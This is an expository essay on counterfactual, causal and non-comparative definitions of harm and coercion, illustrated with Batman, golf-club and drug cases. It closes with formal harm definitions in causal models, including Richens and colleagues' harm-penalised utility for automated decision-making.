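# Defining harm and coercion by what would otherwise have happened, and judging AI influence by those definitions

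## Comparing what happens with what would have happened

Many philosophers define both harm and coercion by a comparison. On this approach, an event harms a person if she fares worse than she would have without it. A proposal coerces her if refusing it would leave her so much worse off than in some reference situation that she has little real choice. The modern debate about coercion goes back to a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick, long before people had to judge software that advises, persuades and sometimes pressures its users.

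In an invented case, a woman has several years of drafts, photographs and notes stored with an AI assistant service that also carries out tasks for her. She is told in a message that she must share her phone's contact list with the service by Friday or lose everything she has saved.

The message looks like blackmail, and it may be, but that depends largely on facts the message doesn't contain. Suppose the company announced months ago that free storage would end on Friday for everyone, and now lets people keep their files if they hand over their contacts. She would have lost the files without the message, so it gives her a way to keep them. But if she has paid for storage until next year, the message puts at risk something she already had. It also matters whether she has copies on her laptop, whether she can download the files before Friday, what the company will do with her friends' numbers,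 and whether the folder holds a novel or old receipts.

### The four parts of the comparison

Comparative definitions of harm and coercion share a form. Take the person's situation as it is, or as someone proposes to make it. Choose a baseline, which is the situation to compare it with. Measure how much worse she fares. Then apply a threshold, the point at which the loss is large enough to count. If $V(s)$ stands for how well she fares in situation $s$, with $a$ for the actual or proposed situation, $b$ for the baseline and $t$ for the threshold, the test is whether

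$$V(b) - V(a) > t.$$

For harm, $a$ is what actually followed the event, while for coercion it is what the proposal says will happen to the woman if she refuses. A successful threat can therefore coerce someone without causing the threatened loss. If the woman gives in and shares her contacts, the company deletes nothing, and the loss that explains her choice never happens. Any harm she suffers must come from something else, such as what the company then does with the contacts.

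Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends mostly on the baseline it is compared with. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, a robber and a pharmaceutical company with a drug to sell might both present the same choice in the same words, "Your money or your life". The robber is making a threat, because a passer-by who keeps her money would normally walk home unhurt and he proposes to change that. The company is making an offer, because a patient who keeps her money would have died of the disease even without the proposal. A baseline can be predicted, meaning what one would expect to happen without the proposal, or moral, meaning what ought to happen given people's rights and duties.

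Measuring the difference requires a scale that covers files, privacy and peace of mind, and one influence can leave a person better off in one respect and worse off in another. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a study written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, point out that a person may gain materially and still lose autonomy.

Some definitions set the threshold at zero, so any loss counts, however small. On the counterfactual comparative account of harm, as Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event is overall harmful for someone if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur than she is as a result of it. Coercion seems to require the threat of a larger loss. If the message had threatened only to reset the colour of her home screen, few people would say the company coerced her, even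 if she shared her contacts to avoid the nuisance.

### What "would have happened" means

Hanna's wording relies on the phrase "closest possible world", which comes from the study of counterfactuals. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, if the company had not sent the message, the woman would have kept her files. Nobody can observe the week in which the company stayed silent, so something else must make the statement true or false.

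Counterfactuals resemble another kind of conditional sentence but make a different claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates the difference with a well-known pair. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is safe to assert, because somebody shot Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would've" is a bolder claim about a different course of history, and it may well be false. Comparative definitions of harm rely on claims of the second kind.

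The usual analysis of counterfactuals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s, uses possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might have been, and some worlds resemble ours more than others do. The counterfactual "if p had been the case, q would have been the case" is true at a world $w$ when q holds in every world in $f(w, p)$, the set of worlds where p holds that are otherwise most similar to $w$. So to judge what would have happened without some event, we look at the worlds that lack the event but otherwise differ from ours as little as possible.

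Nelson Goodman's example of a match shows why "as little else as possible" matters. A dry match lies unstruck in an ordinary room. If someone had struck it, it would have lit, because the nearest world in which someone strikes it still has oxygen in the room. If someone had struck it in a room without oxygen, it would not have lit. Both statements are true, although the second only adds a detail to the first. So the baseline has to be the nearest world without the event. In the nearest world without the company's message, the company still exists, still stores her files, and is still short of money if it was before. A world in which a rival gives her free storage for life also lacks the message, but it is much further from the actual world and has no bearing on whether the message harmed her.

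Judging how near a possible world is to the actual one means weighing several respects of similarity against each other. In *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, Kment calls this the received view, then uses counterexamples to argue that Lewis set the weights wrongly. Ordinary speakers also set weights, mostly without noticing. A company engineer may treat Friday's storage shutdown as fixed and vary only the message, in which case the woman loses her files either way. The woman treats her storage as fixed, so the two can disagree about what would have happened even if they agree on every past event.

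The word "without" can also be ambiguous. Lucas Champollion, Ivano Ciardelli and Linmin Zhang describe a light that is on whenever two switches are in the same position, both up or both down. Both are currently up. Most people accept that if one switch or the other were down, the light would be off. It is much less clear that the light would be off if the switches were *not both up*, since they might both be down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on counterfactuals, Champollion and his colleagues argue that an analysis by similarity cannot explain this difference. In the case of the saved files, "without this demand" could mean that the company makes no demand, makes a harsher one, or deletes the files with no warning. Anyone who uses the comparison has to specify which of these they mean.

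### Harming, wronging and other ways to influence someone

The comparison so far concerns harm, which means making a person's life go worse. It is a separate question whether someone has wronged her, that is, failed to give her what they owe her.

Suppose a bookkeeper steals from her firm and a colleague reports her to the police. She loses her job and perhaps her freedom, so she is much worse off than if he had kept quiet. He has harmed her but not wronged her, because she had no right to his silence. In *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maximilian Kiener explains that to wrong a person is to leave her worse off than the moral baseline, and someone who reports a real crime does not do that.

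Cases where someone is wronged without being harmed are easier to miss. Gabriel and colleagues borrow one from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, in which a traveller with plenty of water meets a man dying of thirst in the desert and charges him a very high price for a drink. The traveller takes unfair advantage of the man, but the man survives, so he is better off than if the traveller had never come by. He is worse off than if he had been charged a fair price, but that comparison uses a moral baseline instead of the predicted one.

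People also influence each other in ways that have little to do with threats. Force moves or confines a person's body, whatever she decides. Coercion influences her decision by arranging her situation so that she has to comply to avoid some harm. Persuasion gives her reasons and leaves her to weigh them. Deception aims to give her a false belief. Manipulation bypasses or distorts her judgement, and can do so without changing any of her options.

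The borders between these categories are less clear than those sentences suggest. Kiener divides coercion into two types, physical coercion, which uses force, and volitional coercion, which uses threats. Nozick dealt only with threats, and many later philosophers followed him. Gabriel and colleagues leave open whether deception is a kind of manipulation or manipulation a kind of deception. They also observe that people generally know when they are being coerced but often don't know when they are being deceived or manipulated. This makes sense, since a threat has no effect unless its target knows about it, while a trick usually fails once its target notices it.

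### Why structural definitions appeal to people who judge machines

A definition is structural, as the term is used here, if it classifies an influence by the pattern of options and outcomes the influence creates, without requiring a prior judgment about whether the influence is wrong. The term is only a descriptive label, not the name of a philosophical school. If the woman has paid for her storage, then before the message she could keep her files and also keep her contacts private. After the message, she can do only one of the two. An observer can record this change without knowing who wrote the message or why.

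*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* classifies theories of coercion along two axes. The first separates theories that explain coercion by the change in the victim's situation from those that explain it by the coercer's powers, activities and intentions. The second separates moralised theories, on which identifying coercion requires a prior moral judgement, from non-moralised ones. Structural definitions are non-moralised and centred on the victim's situation. The paper defends a non-moralised theory centred on the coercer.

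The first attraction of these definitions for judging AI systems is that they seem to require no knowledge of motives. A jury can infer what a human blackmailer wanted, but it is unclear what there is to infer about an AI system. Gabriel and colleagues doubt that AI assistants can deceive in the sense of literally intending to cause a false belief, although they add that researchers can define intention in ways that do apply to such systems. Comparing options appears to avoid this difficulty. The woman faces the same choice whether the message about the files comes from a rule that a marketing team wrote, a language model trained to increase sign-ups, or a bug.

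The other attraction is that people can describe what happened before they argue about whether it was justified. Gabriel and colleagues deliberately adopt non-moralised definitions of persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion and exploitation, and consider afterwards when each is permissible. For example, a homework assistant that keeps a child's game locked until she finishes her sums attaches an unwelcome consequence to refusal, much as the storage company does. Most parents would approve of the assistant and object to the company, but they could still agree on a description of both.

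There are grounds for doubting both attractions. A predicted baseline depends on what the service would have done if it had not sent the message. That depends on what its operators planned or how the model tends to behave, so predicting the baseline may still require facts about aims. The moral verdict may be just as hard to postpone, because someone has to decide whether the woman's normal situation is the storage she paid for or the storage the company was about to withdraw, and how bad a loss must be before refusing is no longer an acceptable option. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* is sympathetic to non-moralised theories but concedes that there are reasons to doubt whether a fully non-moralised account of coercion is possible.

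## Harm as being worse off than one would have been

The counterfactual comparative account is the most popular account of harm, and much of the recent debate consists of objections to it and attempts to repair it.

To state it exactly, let $e$ be an event and $S$ a person. Let $@$ be the actual world, let $w_{\neg e}$ be the closest possible world in which $e$ does not occur, and let $V_S(w)$ stand for how well $S$ fares on the whole in world $w$. Then Hanna's formulation comes to this:

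$$e \text{ is overall harmful for } S \iff V_S(w_{\neg e}) > V_S(@).$$

Harm in one respect, which philosophers call *pro tanto* harm, is different from harm overall. A life-saving operation that leaves a patient sore and scarred harms her in one respect but benefits her overall, because she would otherwise have died.

### What the account gets right

Someone who dies in her sleep at thirty feels no pain, and afterwards there is nobody left to feel anything. Her death still seems terrible for her. The counterfactual account explains why, because she would have had decades of good life if she had survived the night. If she would have had only weeks of agony, the account implies that dying did not harm her overall, which many people also believe.

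The account also covers lost chances. In one of Hanna's examples, a thief steals a drug that someone is bringing to a patient who will die without it. The thief never touches the patient, but the theft harms her because she would otherwise have lived. Similarly, the storage company from the last section harms its customer if it deletes a folder of photographs that she would have enjoyed rediscovering next year, even if she never notices the loss.

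Harm on this account doesn't require a wrongdoer. Ben Bradley, a philosopher who ultimately rejects the account, points out that a falling boulder harms a person in the same way as someone who pushed it onto her would. Hanna agrees, and adds that definitions that require harm to be wrongful exclude the harm done by earthquakes and the injuries people inflict in justified self-defence.

The formula also doesn't settle what makes a life go well. A hedonist can read $V$ as the balance of pleasure over pain, while someone else can read it as the satisfaction of desires. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in a paper also called *Harm*, argues that the formula isn't really neutral, because people rely on implicit views about well-being whenever they assess a harm. This seems partly right, since some of the disputed cases below depend on whether a set of golf clubs makes anyone's life go better.

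### The heart attack and the cannonball

The best-known objection uses preemption, where one cause produces an outcome that a second cause would otherwise have produced. In Bradley's 2012 case, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him.

1. An event harms Batman overall only if he is better off in the closest world without it.
2. In the closest world without the heart attack, the cannonball kills him a moment later.
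3. He is no better off in that world than in the actual one.
4. So, on the counterfactual account, the heart attack does not harm him overall.
5. But the heart attack does harm him, since it kills him.
6. So the account is false.

Step 1 follows from the definition and step 2 from the story, so a defender has to address step 5. Hanna, following Justin Klocksiem, replies that the heart attack is harmful pro tanto but not overall. An event is pro tanto harmful for someone if it is bad in itself for her, brings about something bad, or prevents something good. Hanna adds that an event is also pro tanto harmful if it belongs to a group of events that together do one of these things. The heart attack qualifies because it hurts, and also because it and the cannonball together deprive Batman of the rest of his life, though neither does so alone.

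Whether the heart attack is also harmful overall then depends only on whether it hurts more than the cannonball would have. This is less odd than it sounds, because if Batman knew he was about to die either way, he would have little reason to care how. Bradley concedes that this gives the reply some plausibility.

The drawback of this reply is that no single event in the story harms Batman overall, even though he loses decades of life. Only a group of events together harms him, so the reply needs a theory of which events belong in the group. Neil Feit has developed one, called "plural harm", which Hanna finds attractive. *Plural harm*, a paper on the problems with Feit's theory, gives general reasons to doubt that the theory can deal with preemption.

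Cases where the attacker himself would otherwise have done as much harm or more are harder to explain away. In a story by Alastair Norcross, Knight gets angry with Phil, a philosopher, and chokes him. Knight has been taking anger-management classes, and without them he would have torn Phil limb from limb. With invented numbers, Phil's life is worth 10 if Knight leaves him alone, 6 if Knight chokes him and 1 if Knight dismembers him. The counterfactual account compares the choking with the dismemberment and gives a harm of $1 - 6 = -5$, so the choking *benefits* Phil. As Bradley observes, an attacker could then turn his assaults into benefits by becoming someone who would otherwise do much worse.

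Hanna accepts that this result is wrong if Knight acts freely, and proposes a separate principle for free acts. It compares how Phil fares with how he would have fared if Knight had not freely performed an act *of that type*. The agent's intentions determine the type. But Knight intended to restrain himself as well as to hurt Phil, and without an act of restraint Phil would have fared worse. So Hanna counts only "fundamental" intentions, which explain both what the agent did and what he would have done instead. Knight's fundamental intention is to hurt Phil. In the closest world where he does not act on it, he leaves Phil alone. Phil is better off there by $10 - 6 = 4$, so the choking harms him. If Knight had so little control that choking Phil was the only way to stop himself from dismembering him, Hanna still holds that the choking benefits Phil.

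This repair assumes that people who act freely could have done otherwise, which some philosophers deny, and it puts acts and natural events under different principles. It also brings back the search for motives, which a purely structural definition was supposed to avoid. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, offers a counterexample in which Knight has the delusion that hitting people with a baseball bat improves their character. If Knight had not been trying to hurt Phil, he would have tried to help him by hitting him with the bat, and would have left him even worse off. His fundamental intention would then have been different, so on Hanna's principle the actual choking does not harm Phil. Yet Knight's delusion about baseball bats seems irrelevant to whether the choking harms Phil.

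### The golf clubs

Bradley uses his other case to argue that the account also finds harm where there is none. Batman buys some golf clubs to give to Robin, whom they would make happy. The Joker suggests that Batman keep them, and he does. Robin would have been happier if Batman had not changed his mind, so on the counterfactual account Batman harms Robin by changing it. Bradley thinks this is implausible, because Batman has merely failed to benefit Robin.

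Hanna answers that the account does not turn every missing benefit into a harm. It applies to events, and not giving somebody a present is not obviously an event. Even where there is an event, such as a decision not to give the present, the person would not always have been better off without it. Suppose Batman briefly considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. In the closest world without that decision, Batman may have dithered or never thought of the idea, and Robin would still not have the Batmobile.

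Klocksiem goes further and tries to show that Batman does no harm at all. In his version, Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then keeps it. Klocksiem suggests that Archie was never going to hand it over, so Jughead still gets no hat in the nearest world where Archie doesn't change his mind. Hanna thinks this works if Archie is selfish and his generosity was shaky, but not if he fully meant to give the hat away until a fashion critic made fun of it. In that case, the nearest alternative may well be that Archie ignores the critic and gives Jughead the hat.

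Hanna accepts the verdict that if Robin really was going to get the clubs as a present, Batman's change of mind harms him slightly. Hanna argues that the Joker's meddling harms Robin by stopping him from getting the clubs, and that it stops him only through Batman's change of mind. Both have the same effect on Robin, so if one harms him, the other does too. Hanna suspects people resist this conclusion because they tend to call acts harmful when they disapprove of them, and they disapprove of the Joker.

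The problem with this account is that withholding a more valuable gift counts as a greater harm. If Batman had meant to give Robin a fortune, keeping it would harm Robin a great deal, although few people think Batman has to hand it over. Hanna replies that a large harm need not matter much morally. That is consistent, but it makes the size of a harm a poorer guide to its moral importance. John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to act as they like so long as they harm nobody also looks much less appealing if declining to give a large present counts as harming. A defender could instead count only losses above some minimum as harms, but Batman would still harm Robin by keeping the fortune, even if he no longer did so by keeping the golf clubs.

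### Comparing with doing nothing

Immerman proposes a different baseline in the "worse than nothing" account, on which one person harms another if and only if she leaves him worse off than if she had done nothing to him at all. If Knight pointed out that the alternative was dismemberment, Phil would naturally reply that Knight could have left him in peace, and the account starts from that reply.

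Immerman's *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account* gives two general reasons for this choice. A good baseline holds outside factors fixed, as clinical trials do by comparing treated patients with untreated ones instead of comparing each patient before and after. It should also be neutral. Dismemberment is a terrible alternative, so an act can improve on it and still be very bad. A very good alternative can also distort the comparison. If a woman cheers up a sad friend with kind words, but would otherwise have taken her out for a meal that cheered her up more, the standard account implies that the kind words harmed the friend, even though they helped her compared with nothing.

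On Immerman's account, Batman does not harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs or by giving them to the Joker, because Robin would have had no clubs if Batman had done nothing to him. The Joker does harm Robin, because Robin would have received the clubs if the Joker had said nothing. Immerman's baseline therefore distinguishes Batman's conduct from the Joker's, which Hanna argued could not be done.

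It helps less with the dying Batman. If the heart attack had done nothing to him, the cannonball would have killed him, so the heart attack leaves him no worse off and does not harm him. Immerman accepts a similar result for a gangster who kills a politician because he knows that a rival gangster will do it otherwise. Suppose a bystander pushes a pedestrian out of the path of a drunk driver and into the path of another car. The pedestrian would have died anyway, and it seems wrong to count the push as harming her, so Immerman thinks it hard to insist that the gangster's shot is a harm. Where several people act, one can also ask whether their actions *together* left the victim worse off, which is much the same appeal to groups that Hanna fell back on.

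Neglect is also a difficult case for this definition. If a man adopts a dog and then ignores it, the dog seems no worse off than if he had done nothing to it, because ignoring it is doing nothing to it. Immerman says that the man fails to benefit the dog, and that some failures to benefit are much worse than some harms.

Johansson and Risberg (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, think the account has a flaw that none of this addresses. It goes wrong when someone does two things at once. Suppose Alexander kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song, and would have kicked him even if he had not sung. The kick lowers Brian's well-being by 8 and the song raises it by 3, so he ends up at −5. If Alexander had done nothing, Brian would be at 0. Brian is therefore worse off than if Alexander had done nothing, so the account implies that the *singing* harmed him.

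The account misses a real harm when the sizes are reversed. Alexandra kicks Brianna less hard, lowering her well-being by 3, and sings so beautifully that the song raises it by 8. Brianna ends up at 5, which is better than if Alexandra had done nothing, so the account counts the kick as harmless. The ordinary counterfactual account gets both cases right. Brian would be at −8 without the song, so the song helps him, and Brianna would be at 8 without the kick, so the kick harms her.

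Johansson and Risberg then try to repair the account themselves. One repair compares the world in which Alexander sings with one in which he neither sings nor does anything in place of singing. But suppose he kicks Brian only to show off that he can do two things at once. He would not have kicked Brian without the song or a substitute for it, so the account again counts the song as a harm. Another repair compares a world in which he only sings with one in which he does nothing. This works for the song and the kick, but it fails for a pair of chemicals that cause enormous pleasure together and enormous pain separately. Someone who injects both gives the patient enormous pleasure, yet each injection counts as a harm because it would have caused pain alone.

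Johansson and Risberg's argument against Immerman is strong, but they are less sure of their earlier objection. In that case, Phil asks Knight the way to the library and Knight chokes him. If Knight had ignored him, Phil would have run into Knight's equally violent brother, who would have choked him. Immerman's account implies that Knight does not harm Phil. Johansson and Risberg still find this counterintuitive but now admit that it is defensible, because events that would have left Phil no better off were already under way. The cannonball was also under way, so anyone who accepts this point has some reason to accept that the heart attack did Batman no harm overall.

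### Choosing what to compare

Thieme, in *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, instead blames the habit of comparing every act with its own absence. The same behaviour can be described in many ways, and the comparison changes with the description. Suppose Jill, jealous of the film star Jack, punches him and ruins his career, but would otherwise have shot him dead. Her act benefits him if we compare punching him with not punching him, since she would then have shot him, but it harms him if we compare attacking him with not attacking him at all. The counterfactual account therefore needs a rule for choosing which alternatives to compare.

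Thieme's rule divides all the outcomes that the agent could bring about into two groups, according to how the affected person fares. An outcome is worth wanting for that person if it is more like the best available outcome than the worst. The two acts to compare are the pair that matches this division, and an act harms someone if it is a way of doing the worse of the two.

In Thieme's example, Arya is ill and must choose one of three drugs. The red drug would cure her, one blue drug would leave her with a life not worth living, and the other blue drug would be even worse. She takes the better blue drug and would otherwise have taken the worse one, so on the standard account she has benefited herself. Thieme's account instead compares taking the red drug with taking a blue one. Taking either blue drug is a way of taking a blue drug, which leaves her worse off than the red one would have, so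 she has harmed herself. This fits the obvious judgment that she had good reason not to take the drug she took.

Thieme admits that "close enough to the best" is vague. The account also covers only what agents do so far, and Thieme leaves natural events such as heart attacks to future work. What it implies about the golf clubs depends on how many options one counts. If Batman can only give the clubs or keep them, keeping them is the worse alternative and harms Robin. If he could also have beaten Robin with them, the worst outcome becomes far worse, and keeping the clubs may fall on the better side of the split. As the definition stands, keeping them would then *benefit* Robin. Most people always have the option of doing something dreadful, so this is a difficulty unless the list of options can be limited. Thieme (2025), in *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination*, argues that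 no version of the counterfactual account is adequate, and defends an account that gives a role to metaphysical dependence, the relation in which one fact holds in virtue of another.

One could also stop looking for the single correct alternative. In *Harm and Causation*, Northcott defines harm as being caused to be worse off and, drawing on recent work on causation, holds that causal claims involve a contrast. Choking Phil harms him compared with leaving him alone, but not compared with dismembering him. Northcott argues that this unifies the various senses of "harm" and answers earlier criticisms of counterfactual accounts.

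The drawback is that almost any act now harms someone relative to some alternative. Immerman points out that a gift of a hundred dollars harms the recipient compared with a gift of two hundred, and that a gruesome murder benefits the victim compared with a more gruesome one. Norcross suggests that the conversation determines which alternative is appropriate, and he accepts that there is therefore no basic moral fact of the form "this act harmed that person". *Some Acts Really Harm* (2025) defends the standard account against him, arguing that people who want to avoid harming others, and courts that deal with injuries, need a definite answer. Still, naming the alternative is useful in practice. If two people disagree about whether the storage company harmed its customer, asking each which alternative they have in mind may show that they agree about everything else.

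### Whether there is a fact about what would have happened

All these accounts assume there is a fact about how the person would have fared. Two recent papers argue that this assumption isn't safe, though it seems so in ordinary life.

In *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, Peet and Pitcovski (2022) argue that if physical processes are chancy, as the best current theories suggest, nothing guarantees what would have happened if some event had not occurred. On the standard approach to counterfactuals, they argue, this makes the value of any event for a person indeterminate, anywhere from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. Someone who defines harm as being worse off than one would have been can avoid this result only by adopting a theory of counterfactuals that ignores freak outcomes, which Peet and Pitcovski also consider problematic.

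Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that stories about cannonballs have limited force because they show only that the account gets special cases wrong. He objects that it gets most *standard* cases wrong, because in those cases it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that he would not have been.

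The possible-worlds analysis from the last section shows how that could happen. Suppose a stranger knocks over a cyclist, who breaks his wrist. There may be many equally close worlds without the collision. In nearly all of them the cyclist rides home safely, but in a few a lorry hits him at the next junction. Neither "he would have been better off" nor "he would not have been better off" holds in all the closest worlds, so neither is true.

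The obvious fallback is to use probabilities. Some philosophers doubt that there are facts about what a person would have freely chosen. Hanna allows for probabilities in such cases, and concludes that the account would then show that certain acts are *probably* harmful. That may be good enough for deciding how to act, but it seems less good as a definition, since the cyclist's wrist is definitely broken and most people would call that a definite harm.

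### Accounts based on causes and bad states

Causal accounts of harm separate the question of what a harmed state is from the question of whether an event caused a person to be in one.

The simplest answer to the question about states is historical, comparing how a person fares now with how she fared before. On its own, this comparison fails. In an example from Immerman, a patient's disease makes him feel worse and worse, and his doctor gives him a treatment that slows the decline. He is worse off afterwards than before, even though the treatment helped. Requiring that the event cause the decline solves this, because the disease caused it and the treatment didn't. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a version of the causal account with a historical baseline of this kind.

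This account handles both of Bradley's cases well. Batman was alive and is now dead, and the heart attack caused the change. The cannonball is irrelevant because the heart attack killed him first. Robin had no golf clubs before Batman changed his mind and has none now, so Batman has not harmed him. But the verdict on the heart attack depends on what causing means. If one event causes another only when the second would not have happened without the first, the heart attack does not cause Batman to be dead a minute later, because the cannonball would have killed him anyway, and the problem of preemption returns. *What it means for an event to harm* assumes that such simple theories of causation are false, which is reasonable because there are many alternatives, including the causal models that the next section uses.

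The historical baseline has trouble with other cases. Immerman describes someone who pushes a pedestrian out of the way of a car, so that she falls and skins her knee. He has made her worse off than she was a moment before, though surely he has helped her. A defender can say that the push harms her in one respect and benefits her in another, but weighing the two means asking what the car would have done. Lost chances are a worse problem. If a jealous flatmate burns a letter offering a woman the job she has always wanted, she is exactly as well off as she was the day before, so by the historical baseline the flatmate, like Batman, has done no harm.

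Non-comparative accounts don't compare a person's condition with her past either. For Elizabeth Harman, an action harms a person if it puts her in a state that is bad in itself, such as pain or bodily damage. Harman also counts early death as a harm. Seana Shiffrin associates harm with conditions that put a person's life or experience at odds with her will. On both accounts, the surgeon who saves a patient's life harms her by cutting her open, although he has a strong justification.

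Shiffrin's objection to the counterfactual account is partly moral. She argues that the reasons against harming someone seem stronger, other things equal, than the reasons for benefiting her. In her view, the counterfactual account doesn't capture this difference because it treats a broken leg and a missed present as losses on the same scale. Hanna replies that a definition of harm doesn't have to settle how much each harm matters, since theories of rights and desert can do that.

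Non-comparative views also give the intuitive verdicts on Batman and Robin. The heart attack causes an early death, which is a harm, while Robin is not in a bad state. But it is hard to explain what is bad about a painless death without mentioning the life the person would otherwise have had. Even calling a death "early" suggests a comparison. The same problem arises for people who lose something exceptional. If a drug leaves a chess grandmaster with an average memory, her state is no worse than most people's, but she has lost a great deal.

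Here are the verdicts side by side.

| Account | Does the heart attack harm Batman? | Does Batman's keeping the clubs harm Robin? |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual comparative account | No | Yes, if Robin would otherwise have got them |
| Hanna's revised account | Not overall, but in one respect | Yes, slightly, on the same condition |
| Immerman's worse than nothing account | No | No |
| Thieme's question-centred account | No verdict, since it covers only acts | Yes, if giving and keeping are the only options |
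| Northcott's contrastive account | Yes, compared with living on; no, compared with the cannonball | Yes, compared with giving them; no, compared with never buying them |
| Causal account with a historical baseline | Yes, if being dead counts as worse off than before | No |
| Harman's and Shiffrin's non-comparative accounts | Yes, if death counts as a bad state | No |

Most people first think that the heart attack harms Batman and that keeping the clubs does not harm Robin. The causal and non-comparative accounts fit both reactions, but they don't easily explain why painless losses and lost chances are harms, which are the cases that made the counterfactual account attractive.

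### Doing without harm

Bradley concludes that moral theory should stop appealing to harm. In a passage that appears in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, he calls the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wants better-behaved notions to replace it. Johansson and Risberg reached a milder conclusion in a 2019 paper that Immerman quotes. They thought that the problem of preemption recurred however philosophers adjusted the counterfactual account, and that this was a reason to abandon the account.

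Someone who took Bradley's advice could still describe everything that happened to Batman and Robin, and would have no further question to answer about whether anyone was harmed. The heart attack killed Batman, the cannonball would have killed him a moment later, and without either he would have lived for years. Robin would have been happier with the clubs but had no claim to them.

For moral philosophers this may be enough, since they can attach reasons directly to those facts. Institutions whose rules already use the word "harm" have more difficulty. A court hearing an injury claim has to decide whether the defendant harmed the claimant, and *Some Acts Really Harm* argues against Norcross partly on the ground that courts need a definite answer. Even if the court stopped using the word, it would still have to choose which of the claimant's possible lives to compare with her actual one.

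## Harm calculated in causal models

A program that sets drug doses or steers a car needs its baseline for harm specified before it acts, whereas a court can choose one after hearing both sides. In 2022, computer scientists published two formal definitions of harm with such programs in mind, and the definitions use different baselines. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) compare what a program did with a default action it could have taken instead. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern compare how well the person fares with a default utility, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. Both definitions use causal models, in which equations replace judgments about which possible world is closest.

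### How a causal model answers "what if"

A causal model consists of variables and equations that describe how each variable depends on the others. Some variables get their values from outside the model. These represent background facts, such as whether a patient has an allergy, and together with the equations they determine the values of all the other variables.

Suppose a patient takes a drug and dies. In the model, the drug kills anyone allergic to it and cures everyone else. A patient who takes nothing survives only if he is naturally robust. One patient in five has the allergy, half are robust, and the two traits are independent. The modeller takes three steps to work out whether this patient would have lived without the drug.

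1. Use what happened to update the background facts. The patient died after taking the drug, so he was allergic. His death gives no information about whether he was robust, so the probability of that stays at 0.5.
2. Replace the equation for the action. Whatever led the doctor to prescribe the drug, the variable now has the value "not taken". All the other equations stay as they were.
3. Recompute the outcome. The patient lives if he was robust and dies if he wasn't, so the probability that he would have lived is 0.5.

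Step 2 serves the same purpose as "as little else as possible" in the possible-worlds analysis. The equations determine what changes along with the action and what stays the same, so two people who disagree about the answer can look for the equation they disagree about. The result can also be a probability, which is useful when nobody can say for certain what would have happened. But if the person who writes the equations gets them wrong, the answer may be wrong too.

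### Harm compared with a default action

Richens and colleagues start from the counterfactual comparative account, but compare the actual action with a chosen default instead of always comparing it with doing nothing. Let $a$ be the action, $y$ the outcome that followed, $\bar a$ the default action and $U$ the person's utility, a number for how well off she is. Leaving out the background context, the harm is

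$$h(a,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,y^*)-U(a,y)\}.$$

Here $y^*$ runs over the possible outcomes of the default action. For each outcome, the formula takes how much better off the person would have been, counts this as zero if she would have been no better off, and weights it by the outcome's probability given what actually happened. The formula for benefit, $b$, swaps the two utilities. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the patient who died of his allergy suffered a harm of 0.5 compared with no treatment.

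Judging an action in advance means averaging over its possible outcomes. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2, the drug from the previous example, cures 80% of patients and kills the 20% who are allergic.

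Patients die on Treatment 1 only if they are resistant to it and not robust enough to recover alone. These patients would also have died untreated, so the treatment's expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 harms patients who are both allergic and robust, who make up $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ of the total. A treatment benefits patients who survive with it but would have died untreated. For Treatment 1 these are the patients who are neither robust nor resistant, $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$, and for Treatment 2 those who are neither robust nor allergic, $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$.

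| Out of 100 patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Live, but would have died untreated | 0 | 30 | 40 |

These numbers fit a theorem that Richens and colleagues prove for any action and any default:

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid a]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid \bar a]=\mathbb{E}[b\mid a]-\mathbb{E}[h\mid a].$$

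Treatment 1 raises the survival rate by $0.8-0.5=0.3$, which equals its average benefit minus its average harm, $0.3-0$. Treatment 2 raises it by the same amount, $0.4-0.1$. For any one patient, either the benefit or the harm is zero, so benefit minus harm is the difference between the two utilities. Averaging over patients gives the theorem.

A program that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between the two treatments. It will cause one more death for every additional life it saves. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1, and they propose a *harm-penalised utility* to capture this preference:

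$$U(a,y)-\lambda\,h(a,y).$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the program avoids causing harm. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 whatever $\lambda$ is, while Treatment 2 scores $0.8-0.1\lambda$, so Treatment 1 scores higher whenever $\lambda$ is positive. In general, the program chooses an option that causes one more unit of harm only if it also brings at least $1+\lambda$ more units of benefit.

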